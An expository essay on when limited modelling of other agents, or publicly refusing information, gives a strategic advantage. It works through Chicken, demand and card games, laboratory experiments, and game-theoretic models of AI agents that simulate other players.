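# When limited modelling of other agents is a strategic advantage for AI systems

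## Opponent models and the value of information

An opponent model is an agent's internal prediction of what another agent knows, wants or will do. An agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. The other agent can be a partner or a rival, and Goodman and Lucas (2020) remark in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* that "other agent" models would be the more general term. Poker programs use such models to exploit the habits of weaker players. *SOM* (2026), a paper on agents built from large language models, describes analysing and predicting others' behaviour as a fundamental technique for multi-agent systems.

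Predicting other agents well usually helps an agent, but in some situations it leaves the agent worse off than one that cannot or will not predict them, because the others behave differently once they know that someone is predicting them. A restriction on the opponent model can then be an advantage. This advantage cannot arise for an agent that has no other agents to deal with, which makes that case a useful starting point.

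### Deciding alone

Write u(a, s) for the payoff of action a when the world is in state s, and E for the average over states, weighted by how probable the agent thinks them. Then

E[max u(a, s)] ≥ max E[u(a, s)],

where both maxima run over the actions open to the agent. The left side is what an agent can expect if it learns the state before choosing, and the right side is what it can expect if it must pick one action to serve for every state. An informed agent is free to take that same action every time, so free information never makes it worse off on average, and it does better whenever some state calls for a different action.

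Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the result to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, although most philosophers know it from I. J. Good's 1967 version. The result holds only on average, as one of Pettigrew's examples shows. Someone thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy outside. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so without further information the person stays in. If they learn that it is not raining, they expect 10 from going out, so they go. If it is in fact windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had by staying in, so the information left them worse off. But checking for rain is still worthwhile beforehand. Two times in three the person goes out and gets 10 on average, and the third time they stay in and get 8, so checking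 gives an average of about 9.3, compared with 8 for staying in without checking.

The theorem requires that the information be free and true, and that the possible findings divide up the possibilities without overlapping. Ahmed and Salow, who doubt that the theorem holds even for every solitary agent, spell out a further condition in *Don't Look Now*, that making the observation must not affect any event on which the success of the agent's actions depends. Checking for rain meets this condition because it does not affect whether it rains. Observing other agents may not meet it, because what they do may depend on what they believe the observer knows. In that case, looking, or merely being able to look, changes their behaviour.

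### Chicken

A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to every player for each combination of actions. In the game of Chicken, two drivers, Anna and Ben, drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In each cell below, Anna's payoff comes first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
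| **Anna goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Ben swerves, Anna's best response is to go straight (4 rather than 3); if Ben goes straight, it is to swerve (1 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. When the drivers choose at the same moment, Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The third is a mixed equilibrium, in which the drivers randomise. If Ben swerves with probability p, Anna averages 3p + (1 − p) by swerving and 4p by going straight, and these are equal when p is one half. By symmetry, both drivers swerve half the time, so all four outcomes are equally likely and each driver averages (3 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2.

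A player's security level, or maxmin value, is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Anna's is 1, because swerving always gives her at least 1, while going straight with any positive probability exposes her to the crash.

Now suppose Ben locks his steering wheel straight ahead, in full view of Anna. Ben is now the leader, the player who fixes an action first, and Anna is the follower, who sees that action and chooses her best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Anna swerves, so Ben gets 4 and she gets 1, no more than her security level, even though her information about Ben was free and perfectly accurate.

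Suppose instead that Anna cannot see Ben's car, and that Ben knows this. Ben can still lock the wheel, but the lock no longer influences her. If she swerves half the time, locking gets Ben 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2, the same as without the lock. The drivers are back in the simultaneous game, and at its mixed equilibrium Anna gets 2, twice the 1 she gets when she can see Ben's car.

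Blindness need not have raised Anna's payoff. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, warn that when a game has several equilibria, there is no well-defined way to compare play before and after a change in information, because the answer depends on which equilibria one picks. Anna and Ben might settle on the equilibrium in which she swerves and he drives on, perhaps because he has a reputation for it. She then gets 1, just as she did when she could see. None of the three equilibria gives her less than 1, so if Ben knows she is blind and plays one of them, blindness doesn't lower her payoff and may raise it. Any gain comes at Ben's expense, and at the mixed equilibrium he loses more than she gains. The two drivers collect only 4 between them there, crashing one time in four, compared with 5 when Anna can see the locked wheel.

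Knowing more about an opponent's move can also hurt a player in games without a crash. Bertschinger and colleagues consider two firms making the same product. Suppose the market price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose output simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm chooses first and the other observes its choice, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower's best response is to make 3 and earn 9. The follower knows more than before but earns little more than half as much. It would do better if the leader expected it to make 4 units regardless. But once the leader has made 6, making 4 would earn the follower only 8, so a threat to ignore the leader's output is not credible.

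### Three kinds of limited modelling

Limited modelling means any restriction on an opponent model, and the restriction can sit at different points between the evidence and the choice.

Anna's blindness keeps her from knowing what Ben has done. An agent without this information has no temptation to resist, because it has nothing to respond to. The weakness is that the agent may get the information anyway, for example if a passenger calls out to Anna that Ben has locked the wheel.

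An agent can also have the information and not do the computation, as when it holds a record of Ben's past driving but never works out what the record implies for the next encounter. The reason may be that any opponent model takes time to run. Goodman and Lucas point out that the more sophisticated the model, the less time an agent has left for its own decision. In their experiments with game-playing programs, using an opponent model of any type roughly doubled the time per move. At the other extreme, a player that runs an exact copy of its opponent to learn its move can end up in the same position as Anna in front of the locked wheel. An agent will find it harder to show that it isn't computing than that it lacks the information, since an agent with the data and some spare time could always start.

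Finally, an agent can make the prediction and not act on it. Anna sees the locked wheel, knows Ben can't swerve, and still drives straight. If Ben were certain that she would, Ben would leave the wheel unlocked. But once the wheel is locked, driving straight gives her 0 instead of 1, so Ben may reasonably doubt that she will do it. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) studies a related case in which one player can pay for a chance to learn the other's move before choosing. In most of the games it considers, cheaper information helps the buyer. In one, it hurts the buyer because the other player, expecting to be exploited, more often chooses a safe action that leaves the buyer with less. The buyer would prefer not to have the information, or to be able to commit to ignoring it, which has the same effect only if the other player believes the commitment.

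Present-day AI systems can fail to use information they have, even when nobody intends this. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) had language models play repeatedly against programmed opponents, some of which reasoned about the other player. When the experimenters gave the models an opponent's actual beliefs, taken from the program that ran it, the models predicted its moves better and made better choices. Having the models state the opponent's beliefs or write their own memory of the game did not consistently improve their forecasts. The history of play may have contained the information the models lacked, but these extra steps did not reliably help them extract it. Such a limit is simply a handicap unless opponents know about it and change their play in response.

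### Judging a claimed advantage

Anna gained only because Ben knew that she could not see. The four combinations of what she can see and what Ben believes she can see give her the following average payoffs, assuming that Ben locks the wheel if he thinks she can see it and otherwise swerves half the time, and that Anna also swerves half the time when blind.

| | Ben believes Anna can see | Ben believes Anna cannot see |
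|---|---|---|
| **Anna can see** | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Anna cannot see** | 0.5 | 2 |

Anna does worst when she is secretly blind, because Ben locks the wheel and she drives into him half the time. She does best when she can secretly see. Within either column, seeing earns her half a point more than not seeing. Blindness has an advantage only if you compare the top left cell with the bottom right, and between those cells Ben's belief changes along with Anna's eyesight. Neyman (1991) made this a general objection in *The Positive Value of Information*, arguing that the classical finding that information can hurt a player rests on comparing equilibria of two different games. If one embeds both situations in a single larger game, a player whose information alone improves cannot be worse off at equilibrium. This is correct, and it means the harm comes from what others believe. It is less reassuring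 for an agent whose abilities are public, since that agent cannot improve its eyesight without also changing Ben's belief.

It also matters whether the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Chicken is not zero-sum, because its payoffs add up to 6, 5 or 0 depending on the outcome. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) shows that in a broad class of zero-sum games, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it. A solitary agent cannot be hurt by information because it can always ignore what it learns. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) cautions that this reasoning does not carry over directly to games, because the opponent may react to the fact that the player has learned something. The conclusion still holds because, in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium, a player's equilibrium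 payoff equals its security level, which is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. Extra information can only add to the strategies the player can use to secure that payoff, so it cannot lower it.

Outside that class, information can hurt every player at once. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell an example from Bassan and colleagues in which one player guesses the colour of a card aloud and then a second player guesses. Matching guesses pay $2 each. If the guesses differ, the correct player gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If neither player has seen the card, the second names the other colour, and each can expect $3 on average. If both see the card first, both name its true colour and get only $2 each.

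Asking whether a game is zero-sum also helps to identify results that only look like an advantage from limited modelling. Goodman and Lucas tested planning programs in a simplified war game, which is zero-sum. One planner, which evolves sequences of moves by trial and mutation, won 57.0 per cent of its games on average in a tournament when it assumed that the enemy would do nothing, and at most 53.9 per cent when it used one of several hand-written models. The hand-written models were wrong about most of the opponents, and the planner built long plans on their errors. No opponent in the tournament was responding to the planner's reputation for ignorance. A different planner, which searches a branching tree of possible moves, did best in its own tournament when it modelled the enemy as running the same search, winning 54.5 per cent of its games, against 53.4 per cent with no model. A mistaken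 model is not information in the sense of the theorems, and the remedy is a better model or a planner that relies on the model less.

The limit is a disadvantage against a non-strategic opponent, whose behaviour does not depend on what it believes about the agent. Suppose the oncoming vehicle swerves with a fixed probability p, because of a faulty steering column or the driver's habit. If Anna can see what it does, she goes straight when it swerves and swerves when it does not, and averages 1 + 3p. If she is blind and swerves half the time, she averages 0.5 + 3p. Blindness loses her half a point whatever the value of p, and brings no benefit because it cannot change what the other vehicle does. If she knew p, she could adjust her own odds and lose less. Against a strategic Ben at the mixed equilibrium, blindness gains her a full point, 2 instead of 1. On these figures, publicly known blindness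 is worthwhile only if more than one in three of the drivers she meets would have locked the wheel if they knew she could see it.

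## Publicly refusing to learn about the other player

Unlike Anna, who did not choose her blindness, people and firms can often choose whether to learn something. For example, a negotiator can decline to read a file on the other side, and a bidder can submit an offer before a report comes out. Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn something because others would act against your interests if they knew you had learned it.

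### Ignorance as a commitment

Much of the theory starts from *The Strategy of Conflict*, a 1960 book in which the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) examined how people can gain by limiting their own options. In one example, a couple are arguing by telephone over where to meet for dinner, and the wife wins by announcing where she is going and hanging up. Her husband can't threaten to go somewhere else because she would not hear him, so he can only join her or eat alone.

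A player can sometimes gain by not seeing a signal. Schelling observes that children are skilled at avoiding a parent's warning glance, because a parent who knows the child saw it has to punish disobedience. Similarly, a policeman must ticket a motorist who looks at his signals and defies them, but if the motorist never looks, he seems merely stupid, and a busy policeman has little reason to stop him.

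The other side has to know about the ignorance. Schelling advises soldiers facing a riot to keep moving, catch nobody's eye and show no reaction to jeers, so that the rioters can see that no message is getting through. A rioter who wrongly thinks the soldiers can hear a threat may make it, fail to influence them, and then have to carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off. The secretly blind Anna has the same problem when she drives into Ben's locked car. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) quotes Schelling's condition that ignorance can be an advantage if it is "recognized and taken into account by an opponent".

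Refusing information is also much easier than forgetting it. Schelling points out that no player can convincingly commit to forgetting something, so people rely on third parties. A government that wants honest income figures for its statistics has to guarantee that the statistical office won't share them with the tax office. A mediator can compare two bargainers' offers and announce only whether they are compatible. The bargainers could not check this themselves without learning each other's offers. Both sides have to trust the third party in such arrangements, and whether an AI system could offer comparable proof is a separate problem.

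### Looking at a card

The card-guessing game, in which two players take turns naming a card's colour aloud, also shows what happens when only one of them looks at the card. Suppose the card is red or black and the payoffs are more lopsided: 50 for a player who alone is right, 1 each if both are right, and nothing for a wrong answer. If neither has looked, the second speaker again does best by naming the other colour, so each player expects 25.

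Now suppose the first speaker has looked, and the second speaker knows that the first speaker has looked. The first speaker should name the true colour, because a wrong answer earns nothing whatever the second speaker does. The second speaker repeats that colour, and both get 1. The first speaker gets 24 less than without looking, because the answer reveals the colour to the second speaker.

The order of moves matters. The second speaker gains slightly from looking in public, because nobody acts on the second answer. If only the second speaker looks, the first guesses and the second names the true colour. They agree half the time, so the second speaker averages 25.5 and the first 0.5.

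The same game shows why information cannot hurt a player if others do not know the player has it. Suppose the second speaker believes with probability q that the first has looked. The second speaker then expects q + 0.5(1 − q) from repeating the first answer and 25(1 − q) from contradicting it, so contradicting is better when q is below 49/51, or about 96 per cent. Whatever the second speaker believes, looking doubles the first speaker's expected payoff, from 25 to 50 if the second speaker contradicts the answer and from 0.5 to 1 if the second speaker repeats it.

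This illustrates Neyman's result. A first speaker who has looked might give the same answer as one who has not, so the second speaker cannot treat the two differently. A player who has looked could behave as if uninformed and get what an uninformed player gets, so the information cannot lower the payoff. The loss from 50 to 1 comes entirely from the rise in q. With these payoffs, the first speaker is harmed only if the second is almost certain that the first has looked, so even a 4 per cent chance that the first has not looked is enough protection. If the prize for being the only one right were smaller, the second speaker would start copying at a lower q.

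### An unseen demand

The most dangerous thing to know is often what the other player has done, rather than a fact about the world like the card. Suppose two players can share 10 coins. Each demands a whole number of coins, and if the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. The first player demands 9, and the second player sees this before choosing. The second player can get 1 coin by demanding 1, or nothing by demanding more. A second player who cares only about coins will demand 1, and the first player demands 9 because they know this.

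If the second player has publicly refused to look, a demand for 9 can no longer influence what that player asks for. The first player has to guess the second's demand, as in a game with simultaneous moves. An equal split is now an equilibrium, because 5 is each player's best response to a demand for 5. But so is every other pair of demands that adds up to 10, including 9 for the first player and 1 for the second, so the refusal doesn't guarantee an equal split.

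In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) analyse this game and then run it as an experiment. They assume that players who cannot see each other's demands settle on an equal split because it stands out, which makes refusing to look clearly the better choice. They credit a reviewer with a weaker argument that does not need this assumption. A second player who looks gets at most one coin, so refusing to look does at least as well if it leads to any equilibrium that gives the second player at least one coin.

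This changes if the first player cannot observe the refusal. If the second player looks at the first player's demand and then demands whatever is left, she does at least as well as with any blind demand, whatever the first player demands, and in some cases better. Poulsen and Roos show that a second player who avoids such inferior strategies will therefore look. The first player foresees this and demands nearly everything.

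A follower may not need to give up all information about the leader's output. Take the two competing firms again, where the leader makes 6 units and the follower responds with 3. Suppose the follower occasionally misreads the leader's output, and any reading is possible whatever the leader makes. In an equilibrium where neither firm randomises, the follower already knows what the leader's strategy prescribes, so it attributes any other reading to error and keeps to its planned output. The leader can then change its output without provoking a reaction. If the follower always makes 3, the leader's best response is 4.5 units, which earns it 20.25 instead of 18, so making 6 cannot be part of such an equilibrium. The only outputs that are best responses to each other are 4 and 4, the same as if the firms had moved simultaneously.

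Kyle Bagwell published this argument in 1995 in *Commitment and Observability in Games*. It covers only equilibria without randomisation, where any chance of error, however small, removes the leader's advantage. If the leader randomises, the follower learns something new from the reading and again has a reason to respond to it.

### Games in which information helps everyone

In some games, players cannot gain from strategic ignorance, even when it is public. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games where, under the better information, a single combination of payoffs is best for all players at once. That combination is an equilibrium outcome, and no equilibrium under poorer information gives any player more.

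Two colleagues each earn 10 if both reach the right one of two meeting places, and nothing otherwise. They satisfy the condition once they know which place is right. Neither can earn more than 10, so neither has a reason to stay ignorant of the place or of where the other is heading. They might still miss each other. The theorem compares the payoffs possible in equilibrium and does not guarantee that players will reach the best equilibrium. A single decision-maker always satisfies the condition, because the best payoff for the only player is the best for everyone.

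The card game fails the condition because each player would most like to be the only one who is right. Bassan and colleagues also prove that the condition cannot be relaxed if one looks only at which payoffs are possible. For any set of possible payoffs in which no single combination is best for everyone, they can construct a game where some player strictly prefers an equilibrium under poorer information to every equilibrium under better information. The possible payoffs alone are therefore not enough to rule out harm from better information, though such harm does not occur in every game where interests diverge.

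Bertschinger and colleagues' warning about games with several equilibria applies to many examples of harmful information, since one can often get the result by picking a good equilibrium for the ignorant player and a bad one for the informed player. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, show that the harm can occur even when the equilibrium is unique. In the global games they study, where players have uncertain information about underlying economic conditions, a better informed player can earn less than a poorly informed rival. The better informed player knows more about the economy but may be less sure what the rival will do.

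### Refusing information that someone else supplies

An outsider often decides what the players may learn. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, call an outsider with relevant information a maven. They define the "inducible set" as the outcomes the maven can make the only equilibrium by passing on information, and they use this set to calculate the value of the maven's information. A maven can have power over the players without helping them. In the card game, a maven who has seen the card could publicly offer to tell the first speaker its colour. If the first speaker had no way to refuse, each player would pay up to 24 to keep the maven quiet.

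In *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025), a designer first decides what information each player can see. Each player then publicly and irrevocably chooses whether to look at it or ignore it, before anyone acts.

The paper's opening example is a government agency buying internet connectivity. The agency needs one of two technical solutions, each equally likely, and bidders could learn which one from a report on its operations. A small company can invest in either solution, or invest in neither and bid high. Its large rival, which does not invest in special solutions, bids high or low.

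If both read the report, the small company always does best by investing in the right solution. This earns it 3 if the rival bids high and 1 if the rival bids low, compared with 2 and 0 if it doesn't invest. The rival's best response is a low bid, so each company gets 1.

Suppose instead that the small company visibly hasn't read the report, perhaps because it submitted its bid beforehand. Investing without reading it earns the company 1.5 on average if the rival bids high and −0.5 if the rival bids low. Not investing is better in both cases. The rival knows this, so it bids high and each company gets 2. The refusal benefits both companies equally, but the agency, which wanted low bids and the right solution, gets 0 instead of 1.

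The agency could try to make looking more attractive by changing what it reveals. Taneva and Wiseman show that a designer can do this by raising what a player earns by looking or by lowering what the player earns by refusing, for example by giving the other players information they would use against one who refused. As a result, a designer may need to provide information that would be useless or even counterproductive if nobody could refuse it, or to give different information to players in identical positions.

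Taneva and Wiseman prove that the right to refuse can hurt the players who have it. In some games, all of them end up with less than if they had to look, even though the designer is trying to maximise their payoffs. If nobody refuses, the players still have any information that the designer supplied to deter a refusal, and it can change how they act. So a player cannot work out the value of being able to refuse from the existing information alone, because whoever supplies the information will adapt to the refusal.

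These results depend on players choosing publicly and irrevocably whether to look. Otherwise, looking would never be worse than ignoring, and the designer could rely on the players to look. The closest real case Taneva and Wiseman give is the United States Forest Service's auctions of timber contracts, in which bidders can choose whether to inspect parts of a tract before bidding.

### Ignorance that protects a threat or a promise

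A refusal to learn can also change what a player will want to do later. Suppose an employer hires workers for a year at a time and can replace them with new applicants, half of whom are able. An able worker succeeds 90 per cent of the time with effort and 30 per cent without it, while other workers succeed 30 per cent of the time either way. If the employer sees only results and expects able workers to make an effort, a worker who fails has a one in eight chance of being able, so the employer does better to hire a new applicant. An able worker can therefore cut the risk of dismissal from 70 per cent to 10 per cent by making an effort.

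An employer who learns how able each worker is will want to keep the able ones even after a failure. Able workers know this and have less reason to work hard. Without that knowledge, the employer could not tell whether poor results came from an able worker or a less able one, and only this made the threat of dismissal credible. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) makes the general argument that an employer or customer may prefer to keep some distance, because knowing the reasons for a failure makes it harder to carry out a threat to end the relationship.

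One player's ignorance can also protect the other player. Taneva and Wiseman, in an earlier version of their paper, describe a line of research on investments whose benefits a more powerful partner could seize. A buyer who knows a supplier's exact production costs can offer a price that barely covers them. The supplier foresees this and does not invest in a machine that would lower the costs. If the buyer publicly gives up access to the cost figures, it risks a refusal by offering such a low price. The supplier can then expect to keep part of the saving, which makes the investment worthwhile, and the buyer may gain from it too.

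In the envelope game, which Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak introduced in 2015, refusing to learn how tempting it is to let a partner down makes a player a reliable partner. Each round, an envelope contains this information. The player chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or defects. The partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship.

Suppose cooperating earns the player 2 a round, and that after each round the relationship has an 80 per cent chance of surviving outside events. Permanent cooperation is then worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. The temptation to defect is worth 3 in 90 per cent of rounds and 30 in the other 10 per cent. A player who opens the envelope and finds 30 will defect, because 30 is more than the 10 from permanent cooperation. The partner gains 1 when the player cooperates and loses 20 when the player defects. Staying with a player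 who opens the envelope therefore brings the partner an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 a round, so the partner leaves any player who opens it.

Knowing this, a player who looks may as well defect at once, which earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7 on average. Cooperating without looking earns 10. The player sometimes forgoes 30 without knowing it, but keeps a relationship that the partner would otherwise end. If the partner couldn't see whether the player had looked, the player would look secretly and defect when the temptation was largest. A partner who expected this would not enter the relationship.

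Cooperation without looking works here because the average temptation, 5.7, is less than the value of the relationship, 10, while the largest temptation is more than 10. The partner could safely let the player look if even the largest temptation were below 10, and the player would defect even without looking if the average were above 10.

### How often people choose ignorance, and whether it pays

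People do not immediately see the advantage of ignorance, according to Poulsen and Roos. They had 254 people play the demand game for 100 points, worth about $3.60, in a Copenhagen laboratory. Each person kept the same role for 15 periods and met a randomly chosen partner in each. In one treatment, with 72 people, the second player first chose whether to see the first player's demand, and the first player learned of this choice before making the demand. At the start, fewer than 40 per cent of second players refused to see the demand. By the end, more than 85 per cent refused, and the average over all periods was 70.7 per cent.

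In another treatment, the first player could not see whether the second had chosen to learn the demand, and only 18.2 per cent of second players refused on average. When second players chose after the first player had already made the demand, 11.2 per cent refused. Most people therefore took useful information from the start but needed practice to turn down harmful information. Those who had earned more after refusing became more likely to refuse again. The share who refused kept rising even after allowing for past earnings, and Poulsen and Roos attribute this further rise to a growing understanding of the game.

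Refusing in public paid well. The table gives the second player's average points in the treatments where the players chose before the demand.

| | First player knows the choice | First player does not know the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Second player looks** | 31.2 | 33.7 |
| **Second player does not look** | 46.3 | 21.4 |

Refusing to look was the second player's best choice when the first player knew about it, and the worst when the choice was hidden. When first players knew that the second player would not look, they demanded exactly 50 in about 90 per cent of cases, and second players nearly always did the same. When the choice was hidden, first players demanded about 60 on average. The few second players who had refused to look asked for 49, so many of these pairs ended with nothing. Because players chose whether to look, some of the difference could reflect the kind of player who made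 each choice, but both sides' demands moved as the theory predicts.

This gain took little from the first player. In the public treatment, first players averaged 46.1 points against people who refused to look and 45.9 against people who looked. Standard theory predicts that a second player who looks will accept a single point, but people turned down greedy demands by asking for more than was left. In a version where the second player always saw the demand, about 22 per cent did so when the first player demanded 65, and 70 per cent when the demand was 80. Refusing to look avoided many of these damaging disputes. A second player who would accept anything would have lost far more by looking than people did in Copenhagen, and the first player would have had much more to lose from a refusal to look.

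People may learn more slowly in complicated games. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment on competing firms by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which many participants waited to see the other firm's output even though producing at once was always better, and the share who waited fell only slowly. In the demand game, the danger of a large demand is obvious after a few rounds, but in a market, players also have to work out how output affects profits. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) let people choose whether to find out which of two games they were about to play, and told each person's partner what that person had chosen. Whether the two games involved common interests, conflicting interests or one of each, participants recognised that forgoing the information could lead a partner to cooperate more, and their choices were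 consistent with the predictions for rational players.

Ignorance can also help a player because it affects how others judge the player's intentions. Conrads and Irlenbusch tested this with 592 participants in Cologne, who each played once. A proposer picked one of two offers, and a responder could accept it or reject it, which left both players with nothing. Option A gave the proposer €6 and option B gave €4. The responder's payoff depended on which of two equally likely states applied: €1 from A and €5 from B in one, and €5 from A and €1 from B in the other. An ignorant proposer did not know what the responder would get from each option, but the responder always knew which state applied.

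When proposers had to know the state, 9 of 16 still chose A where it was bad for the responder, and 11 of 16 responders were willing to accept it. When proposers could not know the state, 15 of 16 chose A in that situation, and 15 of 16 responders were willing to accept it. These responders seem to have blamed chance instead of the proposer. Proposers earned €5.69 on average when ignorant and €5.19 when informed.

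Far fewer people chose to be ignorant when they could easily find out the state. In the treatment where responders saw the choice, 23 out of 95 proposers refused to learn it. Responders were willing to accept the bad version of A from 7 out of 12 of these proposers and 14 out of 35 of those who had looked. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the two groups of proposers did not differ significantly in earnings either. Ignorant proposers did better in another treatment, where an attempt to learn the state failed half the time, so a responder could not tell whether an ignorant proposer had tried. There, 21 out of 31 responders were willing to accept a bad offer from an ignorant proposer, compared with 8 out of 20 when the proposer knew the state. Ignorant proposers earned €5.20 on average and informed ones €4.83.

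The choice to stay ignorant was at least partly strategic, though some proposers probably also wanted an excuse for themselves. When responders could not see whether a proposer had looked, only 4 out of 32 proposers stayed ignorant. When the choice was visible, 19 of the 23 who refused to look expected responders to accept the bad offer, while only 10 of them thought responders would have accepted it from someone who knew. The advantage depends on responders caring about intentions, because a responder interested only in money would accept €1 from anyone.

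The envelope game suggests that people may also read a refusal to look as a sign of good character. In 2016 experiments by Jillian Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and David Rand, participants more often agreed to help without checking the cost when others could see whether they had checked. Others trusted participants more if they had not checked, and those participants were in fact more trustworthy.

Simply having the option to learn about another player can change what that player does. Conrads and Irlenbusch describe an experiment by Poulsen and Tan in which responders set the smallest offer they would accept, and proposers could find out this minimum at no cost. Those who did offered exactly the minimum, while a third of the proposers stayed uninformed and offered half. Responders set lower minimums when proposers had no way of finding out, so having the option worked against the proposers.

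But ignorance does not always help in bargaining. Conrads and Irlenbusch contrast two older experiments. In 1960 Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker had buyers who knew both sides' payoffs bargain with sellers who knew only their own. The sellers tended to do better, though not significantly. Siegel and Fouraker thought that the sellers, unable to form realistic expectations, had aimed higher and conceded less. In 1982, however, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found that informed negotiators exploited uninformed ones, making lower offers when they knew that the other side didn't know how much there was to share. The second players in Copenhagen could ask for half without seeing anything else because they knew they were dividing 100 points, whereas a negotiator who doesn't know the total cannot tell whether an offer is half of it or a tenth.

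## When simulating the other player harms the simulator

A negotiator can avoid learning something by leaving a file unread, but a computer program may be able to work out the other side's choice without being shown anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game in which being able to predict the other player costs an AI agent most of the money. A human and the agent each write down a whole number of dollars. As in the Copenhagen demand game, both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total, which here is $10. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know the details of how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, and reasons that it will foresee a 9 and answer with a 1. The human therefore writes 9, and the agent, having foreseen this, writes 1.

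Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev, who described it in 2011, and they find it uncomfortable that better prediction can harm an agent. In Copenhagen, the first player actually moved before the second. Here the two players write their numbers separately, and the agent becomes a follower only because it simulates the human. Its number depends on the human's, but the human's number does not depend on any particular number the agent writes.

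In an online discussion of the game, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, several commenters liken it to Chicken, and one argues that the human has in effect made a binding commitment. Another objects that the human is also predicting, since they correctly foresee the agent's 1. That is true, but the human needs to know only that the agent gives the best reply to whatever it predicts, while the agent has to run the whole simulation and ends up with $1.

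This can happen even when the agent's predictions are imperfect. Suppose the agent reads the human correctly with probability p and otherwise writes 5. The human averages 9p by writing 9 and gets 5 by writing 5, so 9 is the better choice whenever p is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. The human therefore still does better by writing 9 when the agent misreads people four times in ten. If the human knew that the agent was wrong half the time, they would write 5 and the agent would get an equal split.

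### Simulation as an extra action

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, build a general model of this situation. They take any two-player game with a finite number of actions and give the first player one more action, "simulate". A player who simulates pays a cost c, learns exactly what the other player is about to do, including the result of any coin toss, and then plays a best response. If the other player's action is b, the simulator receives

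max u₁(a, b) − c,

where the maximum runs over the simulator's own actions a. The simulated player receives whatever b earns against that best response. It cannot tell whether the other player has simulated it, or at least cannot react. The model lets only one player simulate, which leaves out the difficulties that arise when programs simulate each other.

If the simulation cost c is negative, simulating adds to the simulator's payoff. Simulating then beats every other action, because it earns the best-response payoff plus this bonus whatever the other player does. The simulated player can rely on this, so it becomes the leader and picks the action that will serve it best once the simulator has responded. If c is instead greater than the gap between a player's highest possible payoff and its security level, that player will never simulate, and the game is the same as it would be without simulation.

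Between these extremes, the first player may randomise between simulating and acting blind. It will do so only if both are equally good, so the information must be worth exactly c. The information's value is the difference between the two sides of the inequality for an agent deciding alone, E[max u(a, s)] − max E[u(a, s)], with the other player's action in place of the state of the world. Unlike the weather, an opponent adjusts its strategy to c. At such an equilibrium, simulating earns the first player no more, net of c, than acting blind against the same opponent strategy. Any gain or loss from being able to simulate therefore comes entirely from the change in the opponent's strategy.

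Kovařík and colleagues show that a player typically doesn't simulate more often as the simulation cost c falls, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium jumps. The rate of simulation has to keep the simulated player indifferent between its own actions, and that player's payoffs do not depend on c. Instead, the simulated player adjusts its behaviour as c changes.

Any equilibrium in which neither player randomises also remains an equilibrium when simulation is available but not subsidised, because each player already knows what the other will do and would learn nothing by simulating. In the demand game, an equal split and a split of 9 and 1 therefore both remain equilibria at any simulation cost of zero or more. A subsidy removes the equal split, because the human can then count on the agent to adapt to whatever number the human demands. Soares and Fallenstein's agent is in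 much the same position without a subsidy, because it routinely predicts the human's choice and the human knows this.

### The commitment game

In the demand game, a 9–1 split is also possible when nobody can simulate, so simulation may not be to blame. Kovařík and colleagues give a smaller example, the commitment game, in which simulation is clearly to blame. The row player's payoff comes first, and the last line shows the row player's payoff from simulating.

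| | Column player chooses L | Column player chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row player chooses D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row player simulates** | 2 − c, 1 | 1 − c, 2 |

Without simulation, L gives the column player a higher payoff whatever the row player does (3 instead of 2 against U, and 1 instead of 0 against D). The row player can work this out, so it chooses D and gets 2, which makes (D, L) the only equilibrium.

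Now suppose the row player always simulates. The row player responds to L with D, which gives the column player 1, and to R with U, which gives the column player 2. The column player therefore switches to R, and the row player's payoff falls from 2 to 1. A subsidy would have to be larger than 1 to make up for this loss.

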